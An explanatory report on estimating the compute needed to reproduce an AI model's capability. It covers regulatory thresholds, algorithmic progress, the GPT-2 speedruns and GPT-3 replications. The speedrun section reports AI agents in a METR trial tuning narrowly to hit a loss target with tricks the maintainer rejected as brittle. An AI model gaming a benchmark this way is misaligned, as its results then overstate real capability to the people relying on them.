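# Estimating the compute needed to reproduce a reference AI model's capability

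## What is being estimated, and why a regulator would want it

The compute needed to reproduce an AI model's capability is the least training compute a developer could use, at a given date, to build another model of the same capability. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Regulators need this estimate mainly because the European Union and California both single out the most powerful models by a fixed number of training operations, while developers keep finding ways to get the same capability out of fewer. A regulator who wants the threshold to stay at a certain level of capability has to know how fast to lower it. One way to find out is to pick a model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023, and estimate how much training compute it would take to match it now.

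### Counting the operations

A language model gets most of its general ability from pretraining. It predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make the errors smaller. The usual approximation for the compute is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is a sum: about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make each prediction, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and for those N counts the active parameters alone.

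Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token, so training takes about 6 × 405 billion, or 2.43 trillion, operations per token. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, puts the pretraining run at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, the kind that AI training mostly consists of), which is enough for about 15.6 trillion tokens.

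If a developer keeps N and D secret, an outsider can estimate training compute from the hardware instead. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one NVIDIA A100 chip, which can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Multiplying that weekly figure by the number of chips and the number of weeks gives an upper limit on the training compute, because chips in real training runs work well below their top speed. The outsider has to guess how far below.

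After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended leaving this later stage out of the count, since it usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of. That advice is now out of date, since Epoch AI's *Three Issues Undermining Compute-Based AI Policies* puts pretraining at 90 to 99% of the total when the EU was drafting its AI Act, but reports that developers have since come to rely on other methods that can also use a lot of compute.

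### Why laws use it, and why a fixed line slips

The main argument for using training compute as a legal test is that a developer can calculate it before starting a run, when there is no model to test yet. The company that rents out the chips can also confirm the total without learning anything about the model's design. Compute tracks capability reasonably well for a given set of methods, and it rises with spending, so a high threshold exempts small developers. For these reasons, Heim and Koessler argue that compute is the best available first filter. They think regulators should use it only to choose which models to examine more closely, then base further decisions on tests of the models themselves. The EU presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25 FLOP. California's threshold is 10^26 FLOP, which includes later fine-tuning and which a state agency must reassess every year, according to Orrick's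 *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

The phrase "for a given set of methods" is a problem because methods improve. Ho (2026), in *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*, explains this with a graph in which capability rises with training compute. A better algorithm or cleaner data moves the whole curve to the left, because each level of capability then takes less compute. The factor by which the curve moves is the compute efficiency gain. A model's effective compute is its actual training compute multiplied by that gain. This is the amount of compute a developer using the old methods would have needed for the same result.

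Suppose the gain is tenfold in a year. A capability that took 10^25 FLOP in January takes 10^24 by December, so a developer can reach it while staying well below the EU's threshold. A model that just reaches the threshold in December is as capable as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in January. The rule therefore misses December models whose capability would have taken between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP in January, although nobody has amended it. The number of models above the threshold may well still rise, because developers also use more compute each year. Heim and Koessler put that growth at about fourfold a year. A regulator could therefore have more models to review each year while also missing more that the rule would once have covered.

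There is recent evidence that this has happened at the higher of the two lines. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. His report, *Measuring Model Capabilities for Pacing the Frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), also published the company's own training curves for the first time. The next day, a forum post in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) passed on a clarification that the count includes post-training. One reply pointed out that the very largest models could still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of the models.

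Estimating the compute needed to reproduce a capability shows where a compute threshold would have to be to keep covering that capability, but not where the threshold should be. Heim and Koessler also list reasons to raise a threshold: models above it may turn out to be harmless, and cheaper computing may bring in small firms that the rule was never meant to cover.

### What the figure leaves out

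The compute needed to reproduce a model is measured in operations, although people often state what a model cost in dollars. The price of a training run depends on what chips cost that year, who owns them and how well the developer uses them, and it can halve without any change in how anyone trains models. Converting dollars back to operations is also imprecise. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the main clue was Anthropic's indication that training had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and from this Epoch AI could conclude only that the run took somewhere between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. That range covers most of the distance between the European and Californian thresholds.

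It also excludes the cost of running the model once it exists, which can rise even as training compute falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) compares two Alibaba models released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, used a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B and outscored it. It was also more expensive to use, because its price per token was about the same and it wrote far more tokens before answering. Models that reason at length get part of their capability from compute used at run time, which a count of training operations leaves out.

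Scher does not think the running cost matters much for catastrophic risk, since the sums are small. One study of AI-written cyberattacks put it at about $24 per successful exploit. A commenter on the post disagreed, at least for tasks that are economically useful today, where the running cost determines whether anyone uses AI for them. Either way, the UK's AI Security Institute found in *More Compute, More Capability* that raising the limit on what an agent may spend changes its measured capability, and even how fast the frontier appears to move. Anyone claiming that one model "matches" another therefore needs to state how much run-time compute each was allowed.

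The third quantity to keep separate is experimental compute. Before the final run, researchers do many smaller runs to try out ideas, most of which they discard. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D Compute Explains Much of Anthropic's Acceleration*, treats this compute as an input to better methods, alongside the researchers' labor. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) also uses separate symbols for training compute and experimental compute in its equations. The compute needed for reproduction includes only the final run. In total, a developer will use much more than that if it has to discover an efficient recipe, but may use little more if it can read the recipe in someone else's paper.

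### Catching up and moving ahead

All of this is commonly called "algorithmic progress", but Scher separates two quantities that the term covers. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability level that some model has already reached. Frontier progress is the gain, from better methods, in what the most capable models achieve with a given amount of compute.

Catch-up is easier to observe than frontier progress. Measuring it requires release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute, all of which exist for at least some models. To measure how much of today's leading model's capability comes from its methods, one would have to know what an earlier generation of methods would have achieved with today's compute. No one has run that experiment, so researchers usually estimate the result by training small models with the earlier methods and extrapolating to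 larger scales.

The two rates can differ. Catching up may be faster because the leading model can generate training data for its followers, and because its existence is evidence that the capability is achievable. It may also be faster because the first developer used more compute than it needed. xAI's Grok-3 was the first model in Scher's data to reach one particular score band, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same band about a week later with less than a tenth of the compute, by Epoch AI's estimates. That gap is too large to come from a week of progress in training efficiency. The compute used to train a reference model is therefore only an upper bound on the compute needed to reproduce its capability, even on the day of its release.

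A regulator who wants a threshold to track a fixed capability needs the catch-up rate, which measures how quickly the compute required to match an existing model falls. The rate of frontier progress concerns how capable next year's best model will be. If catch-up is faster than frontier progress, a regulator who used the frontier rate would lower the threshold too slowly, and models as capable as the reference would fall below it.

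"The same capability" also has to be defined, either by pretraining loss or by benchmark scores. Pretraining loss is the average error a model makes in predicting the next token of text it has not seen. It is smooth and precise, but as Kaplan notes, it does not reflect the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards, where models learn much of their skill at science problems and code. Scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, do reflect this later training, along with any effort the developer put into doing well on those particular tests.

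### With and without help from another model

In 2019 the company Hugging Face released DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's language model BERT. Hugging Face made it by distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. According to the account Ho quotes, DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the compute.

If the original BERT training run used 100 units of compute, a developer who already has BERT can produce nearly the same model again with 3 units. This is the assisted reproduction cost, which counts only the final training run and allows the developer to train on the outputs of existing models. A developer without access to BERT, or to any model as good, cannot reproduce it with 3 units. They have to start from raw text and use as much compute as the best methods of the day require, which may not be much less than 100 units.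 This is the independent reproduction cost.

Whether a regulator should care about the assisted or the independent figure depends on who it is worried about. Scher sees no principled reason to exclude distilled models from a measure of catch-up, since existing models will by default help to train later ones, but concedes that developers sometimes cut off access. That seems right. For capabilities already on sale to the public, the assisted figure describes the compute that followers will need. When the only capable models are held by a few companies that have not released them, the independent figure is the relevant one. Developers often do not disclose whether they trained on another model's outputs, so a figure taken from released models often mixes the two.

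### From yearly factors to halving times

Researchers report the fall in compute either as a yearly factor or as a halving time. If the requirement shrinks by a factor *a* each year, then after *t* years it is 1/*a*^*t* of what it was. Setting that equal to one half and solving for *t* gives ln 2 / ln *a* years, or

halving time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln *a*

The last column of the table applies each rate for two years to a model that originally took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

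| Yearly factor | Halving time | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 7.6 months | 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 6× | 4.6 months | 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 10× | 3.6 months | 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 16× | 3.0 months | 8.2 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 60× | 2.0 months | 5.8 × 10^21 FLOP |

All five rates are within the range of serious estimates. Ho's best guess is around 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, and Scher gets 16× and 60× from two ways of averaging the same data. After two years the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 400, even though the halving times look fairly close together. The compute in the bottom row amounts to 31 A100 chips running at full speed for a week. A regulator who based a threshold on the wrong one of these rates would soon be regulating either almost nobody or a large part of the industry.

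### Three methods and one running example

There are three broad ways to measure the compute needed to reproduce a reference model's capability. The first is to train a model with current methods until it matches the reference, and count the operations. The second is to fit a statistical relation between compute, date and capability to many models of different sizes and dates, then solve it for the compute. The third is to search the models released after the reference for the one that equals its score with the least compute.

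GPT-4 is a convenient reference because it is well known, widely tested and close in scale to the European threshold. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI did not publish a figure when it released the model, so Epoch AI reconstructed this one from the hardware and the length of the run, and labels it "low-precision". A rough check is possible because the company Inflection said its Inflection-2.5 model used 40% of GPT-4's compute. On Epoch AI's estimate, that would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, a little less than the 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP Inflection had reported for its previous, weaker model. The GPT-4 figure could therefore be somewhat low, but it is probably not wildly wrong.

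An error in the estimate of GPT-4's original training compute has a limited effect. If someone matches GPT-4 with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, then reproducing its capability takes at most 2 × 10^24 FLOP, however much compute OpenAI used. The estimate matters only for calculating the rate of progress, which means dividing it by the new figure. A twofold error, spread over two years, changes the yearly rate of progress by a factor of about 1.4.

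## AlexNet and GPT-2: retraining an old model with newer methods

Retraining an old model with newer methods is the most direct way to measure how much compute its capability takes today. Two OpenAI researchers did this in 2020 for AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. Volunteers, companies and AI agents have since done much the same for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. They mostly report their results in dollars or seconds, though, so anyone who wants a compute figure has to convert them.

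### AlexNet's accuracy for a forty-fourth of the compute

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) sets a target of 79.1% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. This means that the correct label is among the model's five best guesses for 79.1% of the test images, which is what a public re-implementation of AlexNet achieves. Hernandez and Brown took 15 later designs and trained all but one of them themselves until the model reached the target. The compute for each model depends on the operations per image, the number of training images, and the number of epochs (passes through all the images) needed to reach the target.

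AlexNet takes 0.77 billion operations to classify an image, and it trained for 90 epochs on 1.28 million images. As with text, training on an image takes about three times as many operations as classifying it, so the whole run took 2.7 × 10^17 FLOP. EfficientNet-b0, a design from 2019, takes 0.39 billion operations per image and reached the same accuracy in 4 epochs, for a total of 6.0 × 10^15 FLOP, or 44 times less. Hernandez and Brown report that the compute needed to reach this accuracy halved every 16 months, which is a factor of about 1.7 a year.

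EfficientNet's advantage over AlexNet comes mostly from needing 22 times fewer passes through the data, while each pass uses half as much compute. GoogLeNet, which predates EfficientNet, used 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet in total, even though each pass took more than twice as much. Newer models did not always use less compute. VGG-11 needed 38% more than AlexNet to reach AlexNet's score, although it ends up more accurate if trained to the end.

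This is the cleanest measurement of its kind. The target is a fixed number, and every model trains on the same images, so better data cannot explain any of the gain. Each model also starts from scratch, so the result measures the compute needed to reproduce the capability independently. Most importantly, the researchers counted operations in runs they could observe, so they didn't have to guess how much compute a company had used. The one exception is EfficientNet, whose developers supplied the number of epochs. The most efficient model that Hernandez and Brown trained themselves, a version of ShuffleNet, needed 25 times less compute than AlexNet.

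Even the 44-fold fall in compute depends on some judgment calls. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs, and if its developers had stopped there, the fall would have been 30-fold. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the parameters, also mattered. Under the usual schedule, many of the newer models reached the target at exactly epoch 31, just after the rate dropped by a factor of ten. When Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule, the measured efficiency often rose by a factor of two to four, with no meaningful change in the models' final accuracy. They did little other tuning. The designers of the newer models had been aiming at much higher scores, so more tuning for AlexNet's score would probably have cut the compute further.

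The choice of target seems to have mattered less. The compute needed to score 92.9%, the level of the later classifier ResNet-50, fell tenfold in four years, with a halving time of 17 months. The dollar cost of reaching the same score fell much faster in a public contest called DawnBench, from $2,323 to $12.60, a 184-fold drop, in less than a year. Cheaper cloud computing and better use of the chips contributed to that drop, which is a reason to be careful with the famous figure for GPT-2.

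### GPT-2 for $73

The largest version of GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion parameters. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, has publicly reproduced it twice. In 2024 he used llm.c, his compact training program, to match the original model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending for a short passage. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) reports that this run cost $672.

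In January 2026 Karpathy reproduced GPT-2's capability again with nanochat, a small codebase for building a chatbot from start to finish. This time he used a broader target, CORE, which combines 22 benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge into one score. The original GPT-2 gets 0.256525. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's cost comparison. OpenAI used 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices for 168 hours at $8 an hour each, or about $43,000. Nanochat beat GPT-2's score in 3.04 hours on a machine with eight NVIDIA H100 chips, for about $73. The cost had fallen 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. In his write-up, *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, Karpathy credits better hardware, software, algorithms and data.

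Nanochat's public leaderboard for this task ranks runs by hours on the eight-chip machine (*Leaderboard* notes). By March 2026 the best time was 2.02 hours. The last big cut, from 2.76 hours, came when Karpathy and another contributor switched to a different training dataset, NVIDIA's ClimbMix. A machine-written training log from June, *NanoChat Training Summary and Status* (2026), lists a record of 1.65 hours but doesn't name who set it, so that figure is weaker evidence.

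A second contest, modded-nanogpt or the "NanoGPT speedrun", uses the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. Contestants race to reach a pretraining loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text, using eight H100s. *Modded-NanoGPT*, the contest's own description, takes this target from an llm.c run that needed 45 minutes. The contest began in May 2024, and by January 2025 volunteers had cut the time to 3 minutes, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*.

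Both people and AI systems contributed to the records set in 2026. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 77 records up to March, when the time stood at 1.43 minutes. An AI agent shares credit with a human for four of them. One of these agents noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months, which no human contestant had spotted. In May, three Yale students reached 81.2 seconds in a class project (*modded nanoGPT WR*, 2026). In June, an automated research system from the company Recursive cut the time from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, according to Wang (2026). Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* reports that the same system reached the previous best loss on a small nanochat training task 1.3 times as fast.

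Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, set the newest record on 28 October, cutting the time from 39.9 seconds to 6.7. His method raises a difficulty about what it means to match a model, discussed below.

### From chip-hours to operations

The $73 run kept eight chips busy for 3.04 hours, which makes 24.3 H100-hours, or about 87,500 seconds on one chip. In the 16-bit number format that is usual for training, an H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second. (NVIDIA also advertises twice that speed, but only for a special case in which half the numbers are zero.) The last step is to multiply by the share of that maximum which the run achieved, its utilization. At 40% the sum is

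24.3 hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 0.4 ≈ 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP

The 40% utilization is an assumption, but we can check it against Karpathy's llm.c run, which trained the small GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on about 10 billion tokens. By the 6 × N × D formula, that run took 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP. Eight H100s at full speed could have done 2.1 × 10^19 FLOP in the 45 minutes it lasted, so utilization was about 35%. Any utilization from 30% to 50% would put the nanochat run between 2.6 and 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP.

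GPT-2's original compute is harder to pin down, because OpenAI did not say how many times the model went through its training text. The text came to about 40 gigabytes, or some 10.7 billion tokens. Epoch AI's database entry, which Gundlach quotes, assumes 20 passes, and that gives

6 × 1.5 billion parameters × 10.7 billion tokens × 20 ≈ 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP

The same entry gives 12 as the most credible number of passes. Gundlach uses 10, in line with Karpathy's statement that GPT-2 was trained on 100 billion tokens, which lowers the total to about 9 × 10^20 FLOP.

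The compute needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of 26 to 55 in seven years. That is 1.6 to 1.8-fold a year, or a halving time of 15 to 18 months. This rate is surprisingly close to the result for AlexNet, given that the two models do different things and the two periods barely overlap. The dollar cost of matching GPT-2 fell by a factor of 600 over the same seven years.

The fall was not steady, though. The llm.c run of 2024 used fewer than 30 billion tokens, or up to 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP, and nanochat needed about an eighth of that less than two years later. Some of this drop may come from the change of target from HellaSwag to CORE. Few people may also have tried hard to reduce the compute for training GPT-2 before there was a leaderboard for it. A retraining run shows only that a given amount of compute is enough, so it always gives an upper bound on the compute needed to reproduce the capability.

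### Taking the 600-fold fall apart

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made his own attempt to explain the 600. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that it "might be something like" the product of four factors:

- 6× from cheaper hardware, on the basis that the operations one can buy for a dollar increase by 30% a year.
- 5× from better learning algorithms, such as changes to the model's architecture or to the optimizer, the procedure that updates the parameters.
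- 2.5× from what he calls "optimizations", which fit the software to a particular set of chips so that they spend less time waiting or use cheaper number formats.
- 8× from better data. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, nanochat from a much more carefully selected set of educational pages.

Only improvements in the learning algorithms and the data reduce the number of operations, since better chips and software make the same arithmetic cheaper or faster. On Byrnes's numbers, compute therefore fell 40-fold (5 × 8), and the other factor of 15 doesn't lower the FLOP count that a regulator would measure.

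Byrnes calls this a quick sanity check, says he didn't look into the details, and notes that he has no experience of training language models. He picked his four factors so that they multiply to 600. But the chip-hours provide an independent check on part of his estimate. A TPU v3 device offered up to 420 trillion operations a second at $8 an hour. An H100 offers 989 trillion at nanochat's price of about $3 an hour, which is 6.3 times as many per dollar. The 2019 run would have come to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP at full speed. If GPT-2 took 0.9 to 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, OpenAI achieved only 11 to 24% of its hardware's peak speed, compared with the 40% assumed for nanochat.

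| Source of the saving | Byrnes | From prices and chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| More operations per dollar | 6× | 6.3× |
| Better use of the chips | 2.5× | 1.7× to 3.6× |
| Fewer operations | 40× | 26× to 55× |

The rows agree well, but the check cannot test the split of the 40 into 5 for algorithms and 8 for data, which Gundlach views differently. He thinks much of the apparent gain from better data comes from using data better. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a small dataset for at least ten passes, whereas newer runs use each page once, with the amount of text matched to the model's size. OpenAI might have saved a good deal of compute in 2019 by collecting more text of the same kind. Gundlach estimates that better quality alone, at a fixed dataset size, gives a 2- to 4-fold gain. He also points out that the educational pages may suit HellaSwag in particular.

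Who is right makes no difference to the total, since both effects reduce the number of operations. But if part of the 40-fold fall came from correcting a wasteful original run, that part cannot happen again. The compute needed to match a reference model that its developer trained efficiently would then fall more slowly than it did for GPT-2.

### Seconds are not operations

A speedrun can set a new record without using less compute. In one entry on Brunborg's list, installing a newer version of PyTorch, the software library the code runs on, cut the time by 2.4%. Other entries speed up communication between chips or switch parts of the calculation to 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Nanochat's contestants also adopted 8-bit numbers in February 2026, so the conversion above works for the $73 run but would be unreliable for the later records.

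Gundlach had AI models estimate the training tokens and FLOP for each speedrun record, and found that savings other than FLOP contributed a factor of only about 1.1 to the speedup over the contest's history to that point. The llm.c baseline was already fast software, so there was not much left to gain except by doing less arithmetic. The estimate is rough, but the baseline's utilization of 35% supports it. Even perfect use of the chips would have made that run less than three times as fast at the same precision, whereas the training time had by then fallen about 30-fold.

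Dividing the speedrun's 31-fold fall by the time between its first and latest records, May 2024 and March 2026, overstates annual progress at more than sixfold, because the contestants started from a design close to the one of 2019 and spent the first months adding five years of other people's research. METR sorted the records by where each idea came from, with help from an AI model. It attributed a factor of 6.7 to techniques taken directly from existing papers and software, 3.0 to adaptations of existing work, and 1.6 to ideas that arose in the contest itself. Gundlach therefore spreads the gain over the seven years since GPT-2, and gets about 1.6-fold a year with the data held fixed. Including better data and better use of it, he gets 2.2-fold a year for the small GPT-2, although he warns that this rests on anecdotal information about how OpenAI trained the original.

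### Many attempts at one number

The contestants have worked extremely hard to reach one loss on one dataset. In July, METR (2026) estimated that they had put in about 1,650 hours up to April, worth about $250,000, to shorten a training run that by then cost less than a dollar. Each further 1% reduction in training time took around 16 hours of work. AI agents use chip time instead of human labour. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how agents did about 10,000 runs in two weeks on a related contest that counts training steps. They lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, using about 14,000 H200 hours, nearly 600 times the chip time of Karpathy's $73 run.

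The reproduction estimate excludes the compute used for this search. Hernandez and Brown give the same caveat for EfficientNet, because an automated search over many designs helped produce it. For GPT-2 the omission may not matter much, because the code is public. But nobody can do 10,000 trial runs at the scale of GPT-4, so a developer has to tune on small models and hope the settings still work on the large one.

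METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on the speedrun record of March 2026, and the best two did so by about 1% and 1.5%. One trick they found was to train past the planned end and stop at the first check where the loss reached the target of 3.28. Another was to freeze a large part of the network once the loss came within about 0.001 of the target. The speedrun's maintainer described the agents' changes in general as "mostly fiddling with knobs", and rejected both of these tricks as brittle.

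Tuning to a target is a legitimate way to find the least compute needed to reach it, but the result is misleading when the score no longer reflects the capability. Brunborg's record is the clearest example. The machine's CPUs, which had been mostly idle, build a table of which tokens follow which short sequences in 37 billion tokens of training text. The model gets the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On some passages that occur only a few times in that text, such as some from *Moby-Dick*, the loss is between 0.03 and 0.19, compared with 3.4 to 4.6 for a model without hints. Brunborg says most of the gain comes from more ordinary repeated phrases.

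Eight H100s can do at most about 1.1 × 10^17 operations in 6.7 seconds, even with 8-bit numbers at full speed. That is a seventieth of what the llm.c run took. But building the table is nearly all counting and sorting, which hardly shows up in a FLOP total. The loss of 3.28 is also an average. If the hints lower it sharply on text that repeats, a model with the same average must do worse than the llm.c model on the rest. The model has matched the small GPT-2's loss, but it may not have matched its ability to deal with anything new.

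CORE is harder to satisfy in this way because it covers 22 tests and, under nanochat's rules, changes should work across model sizes. It can still happen, and the March 2026 entry cleared the target by only 0.0006, with a score of 0.2571. For AlexNet, by contrast, Hernandez and Brown did so little tuning that their estimate of a 44-fold reduction in compute is probably too low.

### From GPT-2's scale to GPT-4's

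Training GPT-4 took about 600,000 times as much compute as the $73 run. A rate measured on GPT-2 applies to GPT-4 only if the same improvements save the same proportion of compute in much larger models.

There is some evidence that the speedrun's methods also work on larger models, over a limited range. The contest's organizers have tried them on a model of 1.5 billion parameters, twelve times the usual size, and Gundlach finds the gains there similar, though slightly smaller. METR notes that Muon, an optimizer that a contestant devised for the speedrun's third record, has since been used to train the much larger Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. But the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some of the tricks are unlikely to scale. A learning rate chosen for an 80-second run, for instance, would not help in a three-month run.

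Small experiments can also miss gains, because some of the most important improvements save more compute in larger models. A contest that fixes the size at 124 million parameters would not reveal those improvements. Small experiments can therefore overstate or understate progress, and it is hard to say which error is larger. GPT-2 also never went through the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that contribute to GPT-4's scores, so the rate excludes progress in those later stages.

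If we apply the rate anyway, 1.7-fold a year from March 2023 to December 2026 gives a factor of about 7. Matching GPT-4's capability would then take around 3 × 10^24 FLOP today, and the compute needed would have dropped below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in the summer of 2024. This rate is slower than any in the table of halving times above, the slowest of which is threefold a year. It is probably best read as a cautious estimate, since it comes from models that had no help from a stronger one and includes only progress in pretraining. Even at this rate, a regulator who wanted to keep covering models as good as GPT-4 would have had to lower the threshold within a year and a half of GPT-4's release.

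## GPT-3: replication at full scale, and what a GPT-4 run would cost

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so by the 6 × N × D formula its training took about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about 9,000 times the compute of the $73 nanochat run and 1/67 of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. A developer working at GPT-3's scale in 2022 could afford about one attempt, compared with thousands for the people who retrained GPT-2. Meta's public record of its attempt shows how much can go wrong.

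### Copying GPT-3's size

Meta built OPT-175B as a deliberate copy of GPT-3, described in *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022). It took the number of parameters and most of the settings from GPT-3's paper and planned for the same 300 billion tokens. Meta trained the model on 992 NVIDIA A100 chips, which each reached up to 147 trillion operations per second, or 47% of their maximum. It also released the 114-page logbook its engineers kept during the run.

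*OPT-175B*, a page of online notes about the model, gives the total as 4.30 × 10^23 FLOP. This is more than the formula gives, probably because the training program repeated the forward pass to save memory. That would add two operations per parameter per token, for a total of 4.2 × 10^23. The run lasted from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, although at full speed the chips could have finished in about 33 days. They did useful work only 52 to 59% of the time.

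Hardware failures forced the engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times and to replace more than 100 machines. Zhang and colleagues estimate there were also over 70 automatic restarts. Training was also unstable. Several times the loss rose sharply, and the engineers had to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model and continue with a lower learning rate. At one point they switched to a simpler optimizer, saw progress stall, and switched back.

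Without worked examples in the prompt, OPT-175B did about as well as GPT-3 on ten standard language tasks and worse on three, and both models were erratic on another three. With worked examples, OPT-175B did worse than GPT-3 on average. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their test setup differed from OpenAI's, and they could not reproduce GPT-3's published score on one task even by querying OpenAI's service.

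OPT-175B compared less well with GPT-3 on an outside test. *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (2022) measured whether models can tell if an indirect reply means yes or no, where guessing gets 50%. Given some worked examples, GPT-3 got 67.3% right and OPT-175B got 60.8%. Meta's 13-billion-parameter version of OPT got 65.8%, so the larger model's extra compute seems not to have improved its performance on this test.

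BLOOM, a multilingual model from the international research collaboration BigScience, fell further short of GPT-3 on the one broad test for which both scores are available. Training its 176 billion parameters on 366 billion tokens took 3.87 × 10^23 FLOP, about a fifth more than GPT-3. That test, MMLU, is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, with four options per question. BLOOM scored 30.9% on it, according to *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), whereas *GLM-130B* (2022) gives GPT-3's score as 43.9%. However, BLOOM's developers were not trying to copy GPT-3, and some of its compute went into languages that MMLU does not test.

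The blog post *Why did all of the public reproduction of GPT-3 fail?* (2023) gives several possible reasons why OPT and BLOOM fell short. OpenAI had trained a classifier to filter low-quality pages out of its web text, and neither OPT nor BLOOM used one. OPT's text still contained many duplicates, and BLOOM's came heavily from academic datasets. The post also cites the changes made to OPT partway through training and its 16-bit number format, which handles sudden large values poorly. These are plausible guesses, but nobody retrained either model with one of the faults removed, so we don't know how much each mattered.

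Parameter and token counts determine how much compute a training run takes, but not how good the model is. This makes it hard to infer from an unsuccessful copy how much compute a capability requires. With OPT-175B, one competent team didn't fully reach GPT-3's capability using 4 × 10^23 FLOP, but that amount could still be enough.

### A better split between parameters and text

GPT-3 was also a wasteful thing to copy. In March 2022, DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) presented a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text. It is known as the Chinchilla rule, after the model that DeepMind trained to test it. One version of the rule is a formula that predicts pretraining loss:

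loss ≈ 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

More compute cannot reduce the 1.69. The second term shrinks as the model gets more parameters, and the third shrinks as it is trained on more tokens. For GPT-3 these two terms are 0.06 and 0.25, so the predicted loss is about 2.00. About four-fifths of the avoidable loss came from training on too little text, and a developer could have reduced it with less compute by training a smaller model on more text.

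To find out how much more cheaply, we can hold the loss at GPT-3's level and look for the N and D with the smallest product. The answer is about 15 billion parameters and 1.17 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × 15 billion × 1.17 trillion ≈ 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP

This is a third of GPT-3's compute, with the same architecture and text quality. The figure is predicted from a fitted curve, and models with equal loss may still score differently on some tests. But DeepMind's own trial supported the rule. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, scored 67.6% on MMLU, while the much larger Gopher, trained with about the same compute, scored 60.0%.

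A threefold saving in under two years is about 1.8-fold a year, close to the rates for AlexNet and GPT-2. However, a developer can make this saving only once. GPT-4 came out a year after the rule, so OpenAI may already have applied it. If so, the rule would not reduce the compute needed to reproduce GPT-4.

### The same compute in 2025

In August 2025 OpenAI released two models with downloadable weights. The smaller, gpt-oss-20b, used about as much compute as GPT-3 and performed far better. The *gpt-oss-120b &amp; gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours and gpt-oss-20b almost ten times fewer. At 40% utilization, 210,000 H100-hours come to 3.0 × 10^23 FLOP.

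| Model | Year | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | 43.9% |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 67.6% |
| BLOOM | 2022 | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10^23 | 30.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2025 | 3.6 billion | "trillions" | about 3 × 10^23 | 80.4 to 85.3% |

The compute figure for gpt-oss-20b is rough. The larger gpt-oss-120b does only 1.4 times as much arithmetic per token, but training it took ten times as many chip-hours. Either it was trained on far more text or its training run was much less efficient, and OpenAI doesn't say which.

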